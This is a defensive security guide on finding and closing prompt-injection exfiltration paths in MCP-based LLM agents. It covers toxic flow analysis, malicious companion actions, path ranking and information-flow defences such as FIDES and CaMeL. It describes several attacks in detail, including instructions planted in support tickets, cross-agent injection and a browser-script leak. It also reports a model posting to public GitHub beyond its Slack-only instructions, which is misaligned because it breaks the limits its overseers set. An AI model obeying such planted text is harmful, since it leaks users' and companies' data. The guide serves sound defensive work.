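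Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* lists four factors that can go into a score: the classification of the data, how easy the flow is to exploit, how much the agent can access, and the nature of the sink. It doesn't weight them. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the framework can also combine an agent's configuration with data recorded while the agent runs.

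The first version was a preview in MCP-scan, a scanner now called Snyk Agent Scan. The scanner looks for the configuration files of programs such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, connects to their MCP servers and retrieves the action descriptions. To connect to servers on the user's machine, it runs the start-up commands in the configuration, so Snyk recommends using an isolated environment if the configuration is untrusted. The scanner also sends action names and descriptions to Snyk, which some companies may not allow.

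Because the scanner works mainly from descriptions, it probably can't determine who subscribes to a mailing list or whether customers can read a ticket. It may also miss actions that a company defines in its own code rather than on an MCP server. The reviewer would have to add this information.

There is little independent evidence on how well the scanner finds toxic flows. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested an early version on 120 deliberately malicious servers, and the scanner flagged only four, all with poisoned descriptions. Most of the other attacks were in parts of the servers that it largely ignored, such as start-up code. This is a good reason not to rely on the scanner to catch malicious servers, but the test didn't measure how well it finds dangerous combinations of non-malicious actions.

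*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists MCP-scan as covering four of them, and chaining actions isn't among the four. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) repeats Snyk's own figures, which say its scanner found 90–100% of threats and raised no false alarms on 100 harmless examples. Those figures are for scanning skills (packaged instructions for agents), so they don't measure toxic flow analysis. The paper didn't compare its own scanner directly with Snyk's, partly because the makers of such products don't publish labelled tests that others can repeat.

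Practitioners seem more convinced of the technique than the evidence alone justifies. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the technology consultancy Thoughtworks described it as still in its early stages. By April 2026, Thoughtworks strongly encouraged teams to use it, although it still formally rated it only "Assess".

*AgentFlow* (2026) gives better figures for a related program, which analyses source code for paths from a prompt to an action with risky side effects. The program flagged 238 of 5,399 agent projects (4.4%) and found 4,357 such paths in them. In a manual check of 100 reports, 73 were real. The false alarms appear to include actions that only read local files or query a database. Someone reviewing for exfiltration would still want to know about those actions, because they may read private data.

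The underlying idea is older than LLM agents. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which examines sets of installed skills rather than single ones, traces it to Android research, where researchers built programs to find apps that could leak data by working together. One program covered 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs. An Android app follows its code, however, while an agent's model may or may not carry out a chain of actions.

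A defender can use a scan to check the reviewer's list of paths. If the scan reports a path that the reviewer missed, the reviewer should recheck the labels involved. A path that the reviewer found stays on the list even if the scan misses it.

### When one action collects data from the others

In the paths so far, none of the actions is malicious. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues studied what happens when the application's list includes an attacker's action. They call the resulting theft cross-tool harvesting.

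The attacker describes their action as a useful companion to a popular one, for example by claiming that it checks the popular action's input. The model then calls the attacker's action just before or after the popular one. The attacker's action includes parameters for information that is already in the conversation, and the model fills them in. In one demonstration, an action described as validating a location also received the user's current address. The action's definition was enough to steer the model, so the attacker didn't need to plant an email or web page.

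The researchers built a program, Chord, to create malicious companions for 66 real actions from two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and Llama-Index. They confirmed by hand that the companions inserted themselves into tasks involving 50 of the actions and collected data in tests with 48. The researchers counted an action as vulnerable if at least one of five attempts worked, so 73% (48 of 66) is the share of actions with a successful attempt, not the share of attempts that succeeded. For the LangChain actions, the median success rate for collecting data was 100% when the companion ran before the action and 30% when it ran after.

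These figures may not apply to all actions or to newer models. The researchers collected 281 actions but tested only those that were fairly easy to set up without a paid account. Their program used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

A reviewer should label an action as outbound if someone the company doesn't trust runs it, because that person receives every parameter. If the sales team added an unknown developer's `check_address` action, it would form a path with each of the four private-read actions, and none of these paths would involve an ingesting action.

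Parameter names may not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues collected data through a parameter called `function_data`. They also showed that a server could replace a harmless description after the review. The reviewer should ask whether the action needs each parameter for its stated purpose. An address checker needs an address, but probably not a free-text field for the rest of the conversation.

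### Leaks without a planted instruction

If the company removed every ingesting label from the sales-support assistant, none of the 80 paths would remain. But its four private-read actions and five outbound actions would still form 20 pairs. Any of these pairs could leak data through a mistake or an agent's own initiative, and a malicious user might not need an outbound action.

#### A malicious user of a shared assistant

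A contractor could use the sales-support assistant's wide access to read confidential contracts, much as the employee in the earlier example obtained everyone's salaries. Snyk counts the model's reply as an exfiltration sink when the person asking is untrusted. In that case, each action that reads private data is a complete exfiltration path by itself.

To find these leaks, the reviewer identifies the person with the fewest rights who can use the assistant, then compares those rights with what each private-read action can return. In a public support chat, that person is a stranger, so `get_ticket` should return only tickets belonging to the signed-in customer.

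#### A mistaken recipient

A salesperson might ask the assistant to send a revised quote to Maria when the CRM contains two Marias who work for competing customers. If the model picks the wrong one, a competitor learns the price. `update_ticket` might have a setting that makes a comment public or internal, and the wrong value would show a private remark to the customer.

Nothing in these calls looks like an attack, so a filter for malicious instructions wouldn't help. The risk depends partly on how often staff use the pair of actions. If the team sends 200 quotes a week and the model picks the wrong recipient once in 1,000, the company can expect about ten leaks a year. A pair that scores only moderately as an attack path may still deserve attention if staff use it all day.

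#### An agent that exceeds its instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model took unwanted actions during limited internal use. The newsletter thezvi describes one case in which the model was told to post its results only to Slack but also opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository.

The reviewer should therefore grade each outbound action by what the code and credential permit, even if the prompt names a single approved destination.

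### Ranking the paths

The reviewer can group the 80 paths by their last two actions and rank the 20 resulting groups. For example, four paths end with `read_shared_drive` and `send_email` and differ only in where the planted instruction comes from. For each group, the reviewer uses the ingesting action that outsiders can reach most easily. In this company, that is often `get_ticket`, because anyone can open a ticket.

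Five grades help rank the groups. Destination control, capacity and the chance of going unnoticed are graded on the same scale as for outbound actions. Sensitivity is High for access keys, Medium for personal records and Low for ordinary documents. The fifth grade, the weakness of approval, is High if nobody has to approve the call, Medium if a person sees only part of it, and Low if a person sees the recipient and the full content.

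Suppose the reviewer finds the following:

- The shared drive includes an IT folder with access keys.
- `send_email` has an approval dialog, but automatic mode skips it.
- `update_ticket` needs no approval, and the application only lets the model reply to the ticket the user has open.
- `send_campaign` always needs approval, but the dialog doesn't show the body.
- The smallest mailing list has 3,000 subscribers.

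Three of the 80 paths would then get these grades:

| Path | Sensitivity | Destination control | Capacity | Going unnoticed | Weak approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` → `read_shared_drive` → `send_email` | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| `get_ticket` → `read_shared_drive` → `update_ticket` | High | Low | High | Medium | High |
| `get_ticket` → `search_crm` → `send_campaign` | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |

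The email path should come first, because a stranger could have access keys sent to any address. The ticket path should come second despite its Low grade for destination control. The application chooses the recipient, but the attacker opened the ticket, so the reply goes to them. The campaign path comes third because it carries less sensitive data and a person sees at least the subject and the list before the campaign goes out.

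Many risk reviews turn such grades into numbers and multiply them. With Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, the email path scores 162, the campaign path 72 and the ticket path 54. The ticket path falls to last place because its Low grade cuts the score by two-thirds, although that grade doesn't make the attack any harder.

The order also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If High counts as 5 instead of 3, the email path scores 1,250, the ticket path 250 and the campaign path 200. The last two have swapped places, although their grades haven't changed. Low, Medium and High are ordinal grades, so they give an order but don't measure how far apart the levels are, and multiplying them assumes that they do.

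Multiplying the factors also makes sense only if each affects the risk independently. But approval affects whether a leak goes unnoticed, so the product partly counts approval twice. Extra capacity may add no risk, since even a short message can hold an access key.

A better method is to sort the paths by how sensitive the data is, then check whether an outsider could receive the data and whether the outbound action can carry it. The reviewer can use visibility and approval to order the paths that remain. This method needs judgement too, since a company might reasonably worry more about losing its whole customer database than about losing one access key with few permissions. The reviewer should write a sentence explaining each path's rank so that others can disagree with it.

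### Writing up a finding

A finding has to be specific enough for someone else to check. Zhang and colleagues propose a format, called a "theory-of-concept", for flaws that an analyst has worked out from definitions but hasn't yet demonstrated. It can state the affected function, the type of flaw, the attacker's role and abilities, the assumptions behind the attack, and the resulting harm. A reviewer with access to the application can add evidence from tests.

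The email path could appear in a report like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A stranger may be able to obtain files from the shared drive by opening a support ticket |
| Path | `get_ticket` → `read_shared_drive` → `send_email` |
| Attacker | Anyone who can use the public ticket form; they don't need an account or access to the assistant |
| What could happen | The attacker writes instructions in a ticket. A salesperson asks the assistant to handle it. The model reads the ticket, opens a file on the drive and emails the contents to the attacker. |
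| Data at risk | Customer contracts, and access keys in the IT folder |
| Assumptions | The salesperson has turned on automatic mode; the assistant's credential still covers the IT folder |
| Evidence | The permissions page shows access to the whole drive. A test ticket reached the model word for word. At a tester's request, the assistant emailed a dummy file to an outside address that the company owns, without asking for approval. |
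| Not tested | Whether the current model would follow an instruction planted in a ticket |
| Priority | First of 20 groups: the drive holds access keys, and the model can choose any recipient |
| Related paths | The instruction could also arrive through `read_inbox`, `search_crm` or `fetch_web_page` |
| Proposed fix | Make the application refuse recipients who aren't on an approved list, and remove the IT folder from the credential's access |
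| Owner | Head of sales systems; decision due 16 October 2026 |

The title describes the consequence in words the head of sales systems can understand. The evidence shows that the path works mechanically, but the model's behaviour is untested. Keeping the two points separate helps when a developer objects that the model ignored a planted instruction in a demonstration.

Zhang and colleagues define a vulnerability by whether untrusted data can reach the model in a usable form, because an attack's success varies with its wording and the model. In tests reported in *When Safe Skills Collide*, a Claude Haiku model issued a whole chain of risky actions, a Sonnet model refused, and Opus 4.7 carried out only the download. If the sales team's current model refuses the planted instruction, the reviewer can record that result under "Evidence", but the finding should stay open because the next model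 may comply.

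## Closing the paths that matter

To close a path, a defender can remove an action, limit what it can read or whom it can reach, or try to catch an attack in progress. The first two are more dependable because they still work when the model follows the attacker's instructions. The table lists the remedies in order, from structural changes to partial defenses.

| Remedy | What it cuts | What it costs | How it fails |
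|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an action | Every path through it | The feature | Another action can do the same job |
| Split the application | Paths that need all three labels in one session | Staff have to move work between the parts | Text or saved notes cross the split |
| Fix destinations and templates in code | The model's choice of recipient and wording | Unusual requests need a person | The attacker is already a permitted recipient |
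| Narrow the credentials | Access to data the task doesn't need | More permissions to maintain | The remaining data is still worth stealing |
| Block sending after untrusted text arrives | Paths that start with a planted instruction | Many ordinary tasks stop working | Somebody labelled the data wrongly |
| Ask a person to approve | Whatever that person notices | Time and attention | People stop reading the requests |
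| Filter for injections | Attacks the filter recognizes | False alarms | The attacker rewords the instruction |

### Removing an action

The application's code has to refuse calls to a removed action. Deleting the definition isn't enough, because models sometimes call actions that are no longer on their list, as Li and Gao found.

Outbound actions are often the best ones to restrict. Willison (2026) considers external communication by far the easiest of his three conditions to restrict without making a system much less useful. He welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode because it limits outgoing requests with fixed rules instead of another model's judgement. With the mode on, planted instructions can still reach the model and spoil its answers. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends it only for people at higher risk, because it also limits what ChatGPT can do.

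### Splitting the application

If the business needs all the actions, the defender can divide them so that no session has all three labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

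Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, so a spam email could make it forward private messages. To remove A, the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. To remove B, it could work without real data, for instance in a test environment. To remove C, it could write only to trusted recipients, or send a draft only after a person has checked it.

A session can also switch from one pair to another. An agent could research a topic on the open web, then read internal files after the application permanently turns off its outside communication. A planted instruction might still be in the context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

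In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule for covering harmful changes as well as leaks. Posting as simonw in a discussion of the article, he later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent with those two properties can do harm without any private data, for example by vandalizing a public website.

For exfiltration, it is harder to tell whether a property has really been removed. Meta would accept a travel assistant that asks before booking and opens only addresses returned by trusted sources. A similar restriction on Claude's `web_fetch` did not stop Ayush Paul from using it to extract a user's name and employer. If an application is split in two, the parts also must not share memory or notes.

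### Fixing destinations and templates

The application can choose the recipient instead of the model. The sales team's `send_email` could become `reply_to_correspondent(body)`, and the application would take the address from the conversation the salesperson has open. A planted instruction couldn't redirect the message because the action has no address parameter.

For an email campaign, code can set the recipient list and reply address so that the model can't change them, and can limit the model to approved templates like those of the marketing tool described earlier.

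Salespeople would have to write to new contacts themselves. The remedy also does not stop an attacker who is already a permitted recipient, such as a newsletter subscriber or the person who opened a ticket.

### Narrowing credentials

If a credential can't open a file, the model can't read that file through any action that uses the credential. The fix proposed earlier for the sales-support assistant relies on this by removing its credential's access to the IT folder.

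Restricting a single action is weaker, because another action may reach the same data. Willison describes how Google's Antigravity would not open files listed in `.gitignore`, a list of files that developers keep out of their shared code. One of those files held access keys. The restriction didn't apply to shell commands, and the model identified one that could print the file.

Narrow permissions need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related measure, sandboxing the agent, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

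OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone authorized. A salesperson may be allowed to open every contract, but the application still has to decide which contracts belong in a reply to one customer.

### Blocking actions after untrusted text arrives

The simplest version needs one flag per session. The application sets the flag when an ingesting action returns a result, then refuses every outbound call until a new session starts.

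This can disable much of the product. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks on average across the four groups. When code blocked consequential calls made after the agent had read untrusted text, the average fell to 42%. The rule covered payments and other changes as well as messages, so a rule aimed only at leaks might block fewer tasks.

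### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control can be more selective because it also tracks who may read each piece of data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in 2026, divides it into three steps:

1. **Label the data.** Each item is either trusted or untrusted, and also has a list of people who may read it.
2. **Propagate the labels.** A result is untrusted if any of its sources is. Its permitted readers are the people who may read all of its sources.
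3. **Check before acting.** Code outside the model compares the labels with the proposed call, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person.

If *x* and *y* are the sources and *S* is the set of people who may read each, then:

*S*(result) = *S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*y*)

An email passes the confidentiality check only if every recipient belongs to *S*(result). By default, a model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context, because the application can't determine which parts the model used.

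In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. If the application treats all incoming email as untrusted, the labels change as follows:

| Event | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | Trusted | Everyone |
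| The agent reads Priya's email | Untrusted | Alex, Priya |
| The agent reads Marco's email | Untrusted | Alex |
| The agent tries to email Marco | Untrusted | Alex, so the application stops the email |

The check would stop even a harmless reply to Marco, because the model had read Priya's figures before writing it and the check doesn't depend on the reply's wording. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be Alex and Marco, and the reply could go out.

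Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages allows a call if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read the content. The first condition lets users share private data deliberately, but it would also let the model send the quote to the wrong Maria. To catch such mistakes, the defender should check that every recipient may read the content, even when the context is trusted.

#### FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids some unnecessary blocks by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the calls. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still send the contents to a colleague the user named, but the text can't influence that decision. If the text needs summarizing, a second model with no access to actions writes the summary into another variable.

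These are the completion rates with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under attack, the ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions without checks, but with checks neither it nor FIDES carried out any that broke the policy. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, and the lead grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger model. FIDES did poorly on the travel tasks partly because GPT-4o had difficulty with variables, and with o1 it reached 68% on those tasks.

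FIDES's perfect security score depended on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a defender has to find those fields without knowing the attacks. FIDES also doesn't stop data from leaking through which calls the agent makes or the order it makes them in, the kind of channel that ZombieAgent exploited with links.

#### Adding the checks to MCP

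Microsoft worked with GitHub on a version of GitHub's MCP server that labels text from public repositories as public and untrusted, and text from private repositories as private and trusted. An application that enforces these labels can stop an agent from posting publicly once it has read both kinds, which blocks the GitHub attack described earlier. Support in GitHub Copilot's command-line program is experimental and covers only selected GitHub actions. Text labeled "trusted" may still be untrustworthy, since an employee could paste a stranger's bug report into a private repository.

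*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes SAMOS, a gateway that every MCP call must pass through. Each action has two confidentiality labels, each High or Low, one for what it reads and one for where it writes. The gateway also tracks the session's level. In a case study of the GitHub attack, it blocked the agent from opening a private repository after the agent had read a public issue.

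SAMOS doesn't need a new kind of agent, but someone has to label every action by hand. An action that reads both public and private files needs either a label on each result or a separate version for each kind of file. The work is a master's thesis with one case study and no benchmark, so it doesn't show how many ordinary tasks the gateway would block.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted data. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program of calls. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but can't call actions. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each call. A planted instruction can change a value or affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new call.

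*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, it reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

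All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration where CaMeL protected each agent separately, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent wrote to Julie but also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

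The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. No attack succeeded after the change, which lowered task completion on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. A company that splits its application needs to either separate instructions from data in the same way or stop the parts from passing text to each other.

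### Human approval

Approval can catch mistakes that information-flow control can't, such as a wrong price in a message to the right customer. But the person can judge a message only by what the screen shows. For the email to Marco, it could look like this:

```text
Send this email?

To:              Marco
Reply address:   Alex
Attachments:     None
Message:         [the complete text]
Sources:         Priya's email, Marco's email
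Access warning:  Marco isn't allowed to read Priya's email.
```

The application should fill in these fields from the call and its labels. If the model writes the description, an attacker who controls the model can make a leak look harmless. For a campaign, the screen should also show the number of recipients and a sample message with the merge fields filled in.

Even a good screen fails if people stop reading it. The most direct evidence comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement about its coding agent. According to Willison, one permission request partway through each session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Among those who had already seen at least 50 requests, around 5% refused.

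Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was replacing these requests with its own automatic check. Paid testers may also be less careful than employees handling their own customers' data, and a salesperson may spot a wrong name more easily than a programmer spots a bad command. But if the 13.6% did apply to email, approval would stop only about one leak in seven.

It makes sense to save approval for rare, serious actions, such as a weekly campaign, rather than require it for 200 routine quotes a week. Information-flow control can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only when a call breaks the policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed to complete AgentDojo tasks with the o3-mini model. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48, while FIDES, which uses information-flow control, needed 19. They assumed that people would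 approve these harmless calls, so the test doesn't show whether fewer requests make people more attentive.

The paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the policy into account when planning. With the same model, it completed 59% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text once, instead of approving each later call. An email with ten to-do items then needs one request instead of ten. But if the user misses an instruction planted in the email, the endorsement makes that instruction trusted for all of those calls, so the recipient check should stay on.

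### Injection filters

Filters that look for planted instructions in the text that reaches the model are easy to add, but they perform much worse against attackers who adapt. In October 2025, 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. Willison reports that the paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which were originally claimed to allow almost no successful attacks. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a competition defeated all 12.

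Other filters inspect the model's proposed calls. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the approval study, far more than the testers blocked. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models using the check. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project.

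A filter is worth adding for the attacks it stops, but it shouldn't close a finding, because the path is still there when the filter misses one.

### Fixing the sales-support assistant

The sales team could change its twelve-action assistant, which started with 80 paths, one step at a time:

| Change | Ingesting | Private-read | Outbound | Paths left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch only company-written pages | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
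| Invite only entitled colleagues to calendar events | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Move campaigns to a separate agent | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Allow email only as a reply | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Read only the correspondent's own records | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The first change removes both labels from `fetch_web_page` if the company also runs the web server and outsiders can't read its logs. A company page with customer reviews would still bring in untrusted text, so the application should refuse to fetch it. The change also prevents salespeople from researching customers on the open web.

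For calendar events, the application has to check that each invitee is allowed to see all the data the assistant can read, not just that they have a company email address.

The campaign agent must have no private-read actions, and its merge fields must not contain private data. A person should start the agent directly. If the sales assistant could send it text, that request would itself be outbound and the exfiltration path would remain.

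The count has fallen by 70%, but the most serious path hasn't changed. A stranger can still open a ticket and have the model email them a file from the shared drive.

Replacing `send_email` with `reply_to_correspondent` doesn't remove the outbound label, because the attacker may be the correspondent and receive the file in the reply. The same goes for `update_ticket`.

The last change removes this leak by limiting all four private-read actions to one customer's records. The application identifies the customer when a salesperson opens a conversation. `read_shared_drive` can then open only files meant for that customer, not the IT folder or other customers' contracts. If the model follows a planted instruction, the attacker receives only data they were already entitled to see.

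The actions keep their labels because those records are still private from everyone else, so the count stays at 24. Counting labels doesn't show whether a particular recipient is entitled to a particular record. In information-flow control terms, every recipient of the reply is now a permitted reader of everything in the context.

This works only if the application starts a fresh context for each customer and verifies who the customer is. A stranger could type a real customer's name into the public ticket form, so an unverified ticket shouldn't give access to any records. The salesperson can't compare customers in the same session under this design. A second assistant with broader access could make those comparisons, as long as it has no outbound actions and its answers can't load outside images.

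### Recording an accepted risk

A customer's record may contain notes that the customer isn't supposed to read. The safest choice is to hide them from the assistant, but the sales team may want to keep them because they record what colleagues promised by phone. The leak would then still be possible, and the company should record its decision to accept it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A customer may receive an internal note about themselves |
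| Paths | `get_ticket` → `search_crm` → `reply_to_correspondent` or `update_ticket` |
| Reason for keeping them | Without the notes, replies may contradict promises made by phone |
| Worst likely result | The customer learns the lowest price the company would accept |
| Limits in place | The assistant can read only notes about that customer |
| Alternative considered | Put promises in a separate field; the CRM can't do this until January |
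| Who accepts the risk | Head of sales, 14 October 2026 |
| Review date | 29 January 2027 |
| Reasons to review sooner | Notes start to include other people's data, or the assistant starts replying without a salesperson present |

The person who accepts the risk should be responsible for the data and able to pay for a fix. A developer who only maintains the assistant usually can't make that decision. The path should also stay on the reviewer's list, so that the reviewer checks it again when a change to the CRM or the assistant could make a small accepted leak larger.

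## How much a review of declared actions finds and misses

A defender can only close the paths that the review found, so it matters how often a reviewer working from definitions labels actions correctly. Two research groups have measured this. Their programs have nearly identical names (MCP-SEC and MCPSec), so the studies are identified here by author. Zhao and colleagues labelled thousands of actions and then tried to run the risky ones. Zhang and colleagues examined far fewer actions but checked them more closely.

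### Twelve thousand actions, labelled and then run

Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 MCP servers from two directories and a public list, then queried each server for its actions. An LLM processed all 12,230 action definitions, one server at a time, and gave each action any of the three labels that applied. It gave at least one label to 5,666 actions (46%).

Three people then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. In the next table, their answers count as correct. Precision is the share of the LLM's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the LLM also gave.

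| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ingesting | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Private-read | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Outbound | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| Overall | 85.5% | 98.0% |

These figures probably overstate the LLM's performance. The reviewers saw its label and reasoning before answering, and they spent an average of 21 seconds on each action. People who see an answer first tend to agree with it. The reviewers also worked mainly from the same definitions as the LLM. If a definition didn't say that an action sends data to another company, both would miss it, and the miss wouldn't lower the recall figure. The 98% is good evidence that an LLM can substitute for a person reading definitions, but it doesn't measure how much both of them miss.

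The researchers then ran the flagged actions in Cursor. For each label, their program typed a request that named the action, using dummy secrets and marked text where possible. An LLM and three reviewers read the logs to see whether the action had done what its label described. They confirmed 1,062 actions, which is 19% of those flagged and 8.7% of the total.

About four in five flagged actions were never confirmed, but some of them may still be dangerous, because an action couldn't be confirmed if its server never started. About 30% of the servers needed an access token from a service that the researchers couldn't easily join, for example because it required a credit card or a company login. Others needed a database or a desktop program, and several didn't run reliably even when set up correctly. The researchers don't say how many of the 4,604 unconfirmed actions failed to run and how many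 ran harmlessly.

Tan and colleagues had similar trouble running 91 popular MCP projects. Only 35 completed a basic session. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start, and six failed or timed out during a call.

The 19% is therefore a minimum, and the 85.5% is probably too high. A company reviewing its own application is in a better position than either research group because it already has the credentials and can run nearly every action on the list. If its review leaves a label unconfirmed, that usually means somebody still has to test it.

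The confirmed actions came from 370 servers, of which 82 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, so the problem extends beyond obscure projects. Only two of the 370 had all three capabilities, so a company that approves servers one at a time, without considering what else is connected, would miss nearly all the complete paths.

### A closer check of 177 actions

Zhang and colleagues drew 20 servers at random from 86 popular ones and took up to ten actions from each, 177 in total. Their tests proved that 95 of these actions could deliver planted instructions. MCPSec, which read only the definitions, had flagged 94 of the 95.

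The simpler agent described earlier, which judged each action as a whole, found 81, mostly because it trusted routine operations. The researchers also ran MCPSec with two other models:

| Reviewer | Actions flagged | Found, out of 95 confirmed | Flags without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler agent, GPT-5.4 | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| MCPSec, GPT-5.4 | 143 | 94 | 49 |
| MCPSec, Qwen3.8-27B | 154 | 95 | 59 |
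| MCPSec, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 164 | 95 | 69 |

High recall is less impressive when the reviewer flags nearly everything. Picking 143 of the 177 actions at random would find about 77 of the 95, and DeepSeek got its perfect score by flagging all but 13 actions. Tracing each field still helped. It found 13 injection points that the simpler agent missed, though it also raised 32 more unconfirmed flags. That tradeoff is worthwhile in a company's own review, because staff can often settle a false alarm in minutes with a test call.

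Nobody knows MCPSec's precision, because the other 82 actions aren't proven safe. The researchers couldn't test some of them without a paid subscription, and testing others would have deleted something or been visible to strangers. A few are presumably safe, since the researchers also left out actions because they returned no outside text.

If every unconfirmed flag were a false alarm, precision would be 66%. When the researchers read the source code, they judged 73% of the attack scenarios fully plausible. A reasonable guess for precision on popular, well-documented servers is therefore two-thirds to three-quarters, though it could be much lower on poorly documented ones. The check costs an average of $1.65 per server, so a company can afford to run it before its own staff start reading.

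The study tests the ingesting label, one action at a time. It does not test private-read or outbound labels, saved memory, or paths that cross servers.

The researchers tested one scenario through to a leak. A server for controlling the Chrome browser has an action, `evaluate_script`, that runs code in the open page. The researchers put an instruction in a web page and asked an agent to summarize the page. The agent used the action to read dummy login data saved in the browser and send it to the researchers' server. The test shows that one path worked, but it doesn't measure how many such paths a reviewer would find.

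Neither group measured the recall of complete paths. If errors in the three labels are independent, multiplying their recall figures gives a rough estimate. Zhao and colleagues' figures give 95% (0.992 × 0.958 × 0.996). Replacing the first number with the simpler agent's 85.3% lowers the estimate to 81%, so nearly one path in five would be missing from the list. Neither estimate accounts for anything the definitions conceal.

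### What a definition can hide

Reviewers checked MCPSec's work by grading the flagged actions twice, first from the definitions and again after reading the code. MCPSec's grades stayed the same, so any drop in agreement came from reviewers changing theirs. Their agreement with MCPSec fell from 87% to 63% on whether a result could express an instruction, and from 84% to 67% on how faithfully it preserved outside text. Both properties depend on the form of the result, which definitions often leave out and even experienced security researchers could not reliably infer.

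A test call can easily correct a wrong guess about the result's form, but it's harder to discover that the code can do something missing from the definition. Hou and colleagues scanned 15,452 server projects for places where a caller's input reaches a dangerous operation, or where outside content ends up in a result. They manually confirmed 118 dangerous paths in 87 servers. In 111 of these paths, the input could run code on the server's machine. Five affected database queries, and two let a caller redirect a web request.

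One of these servers is a text editor whose `view` command displays the file at a given path. If the path is a folder, the code inserts it into a shell command after checking only that it is an absolute path, so a specially written path could make the machine run other commands. A reviewer who read the definition would label the action private-read and perhaps ingesting. In practice it is as powerful as `execute-command`, which forms a complete exfiltration path by itself.

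In another server, an action retrieves public reports about software flaws, but its code runs the website's reply as a program instead of just reading it. Someone who controlled that reply could run code on the server without the model following any instruction.

The 87 servers are 0.6% of the total. This is a minimum because the researchers manually reviewed only the highest-risk results and confirmed a path only if it met a strict standard for reporting to the developers.

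Ordinary code scanners may not catch what a review of declared actions misses. Hou and colleagues' program found 30 of 32 publicly known MCP flaws. Among general-purpose scanners, CodeQL found 1, Semgrep 8 and Snyk Code 10. MCPScan, which was made for MCP, found 11. The test set contained no safe code, so the comparison doesn't show how many false alarms each program raises. Still, a clean report from a general-purpose scanner is weak evidence that an MCP server does only what it declares.

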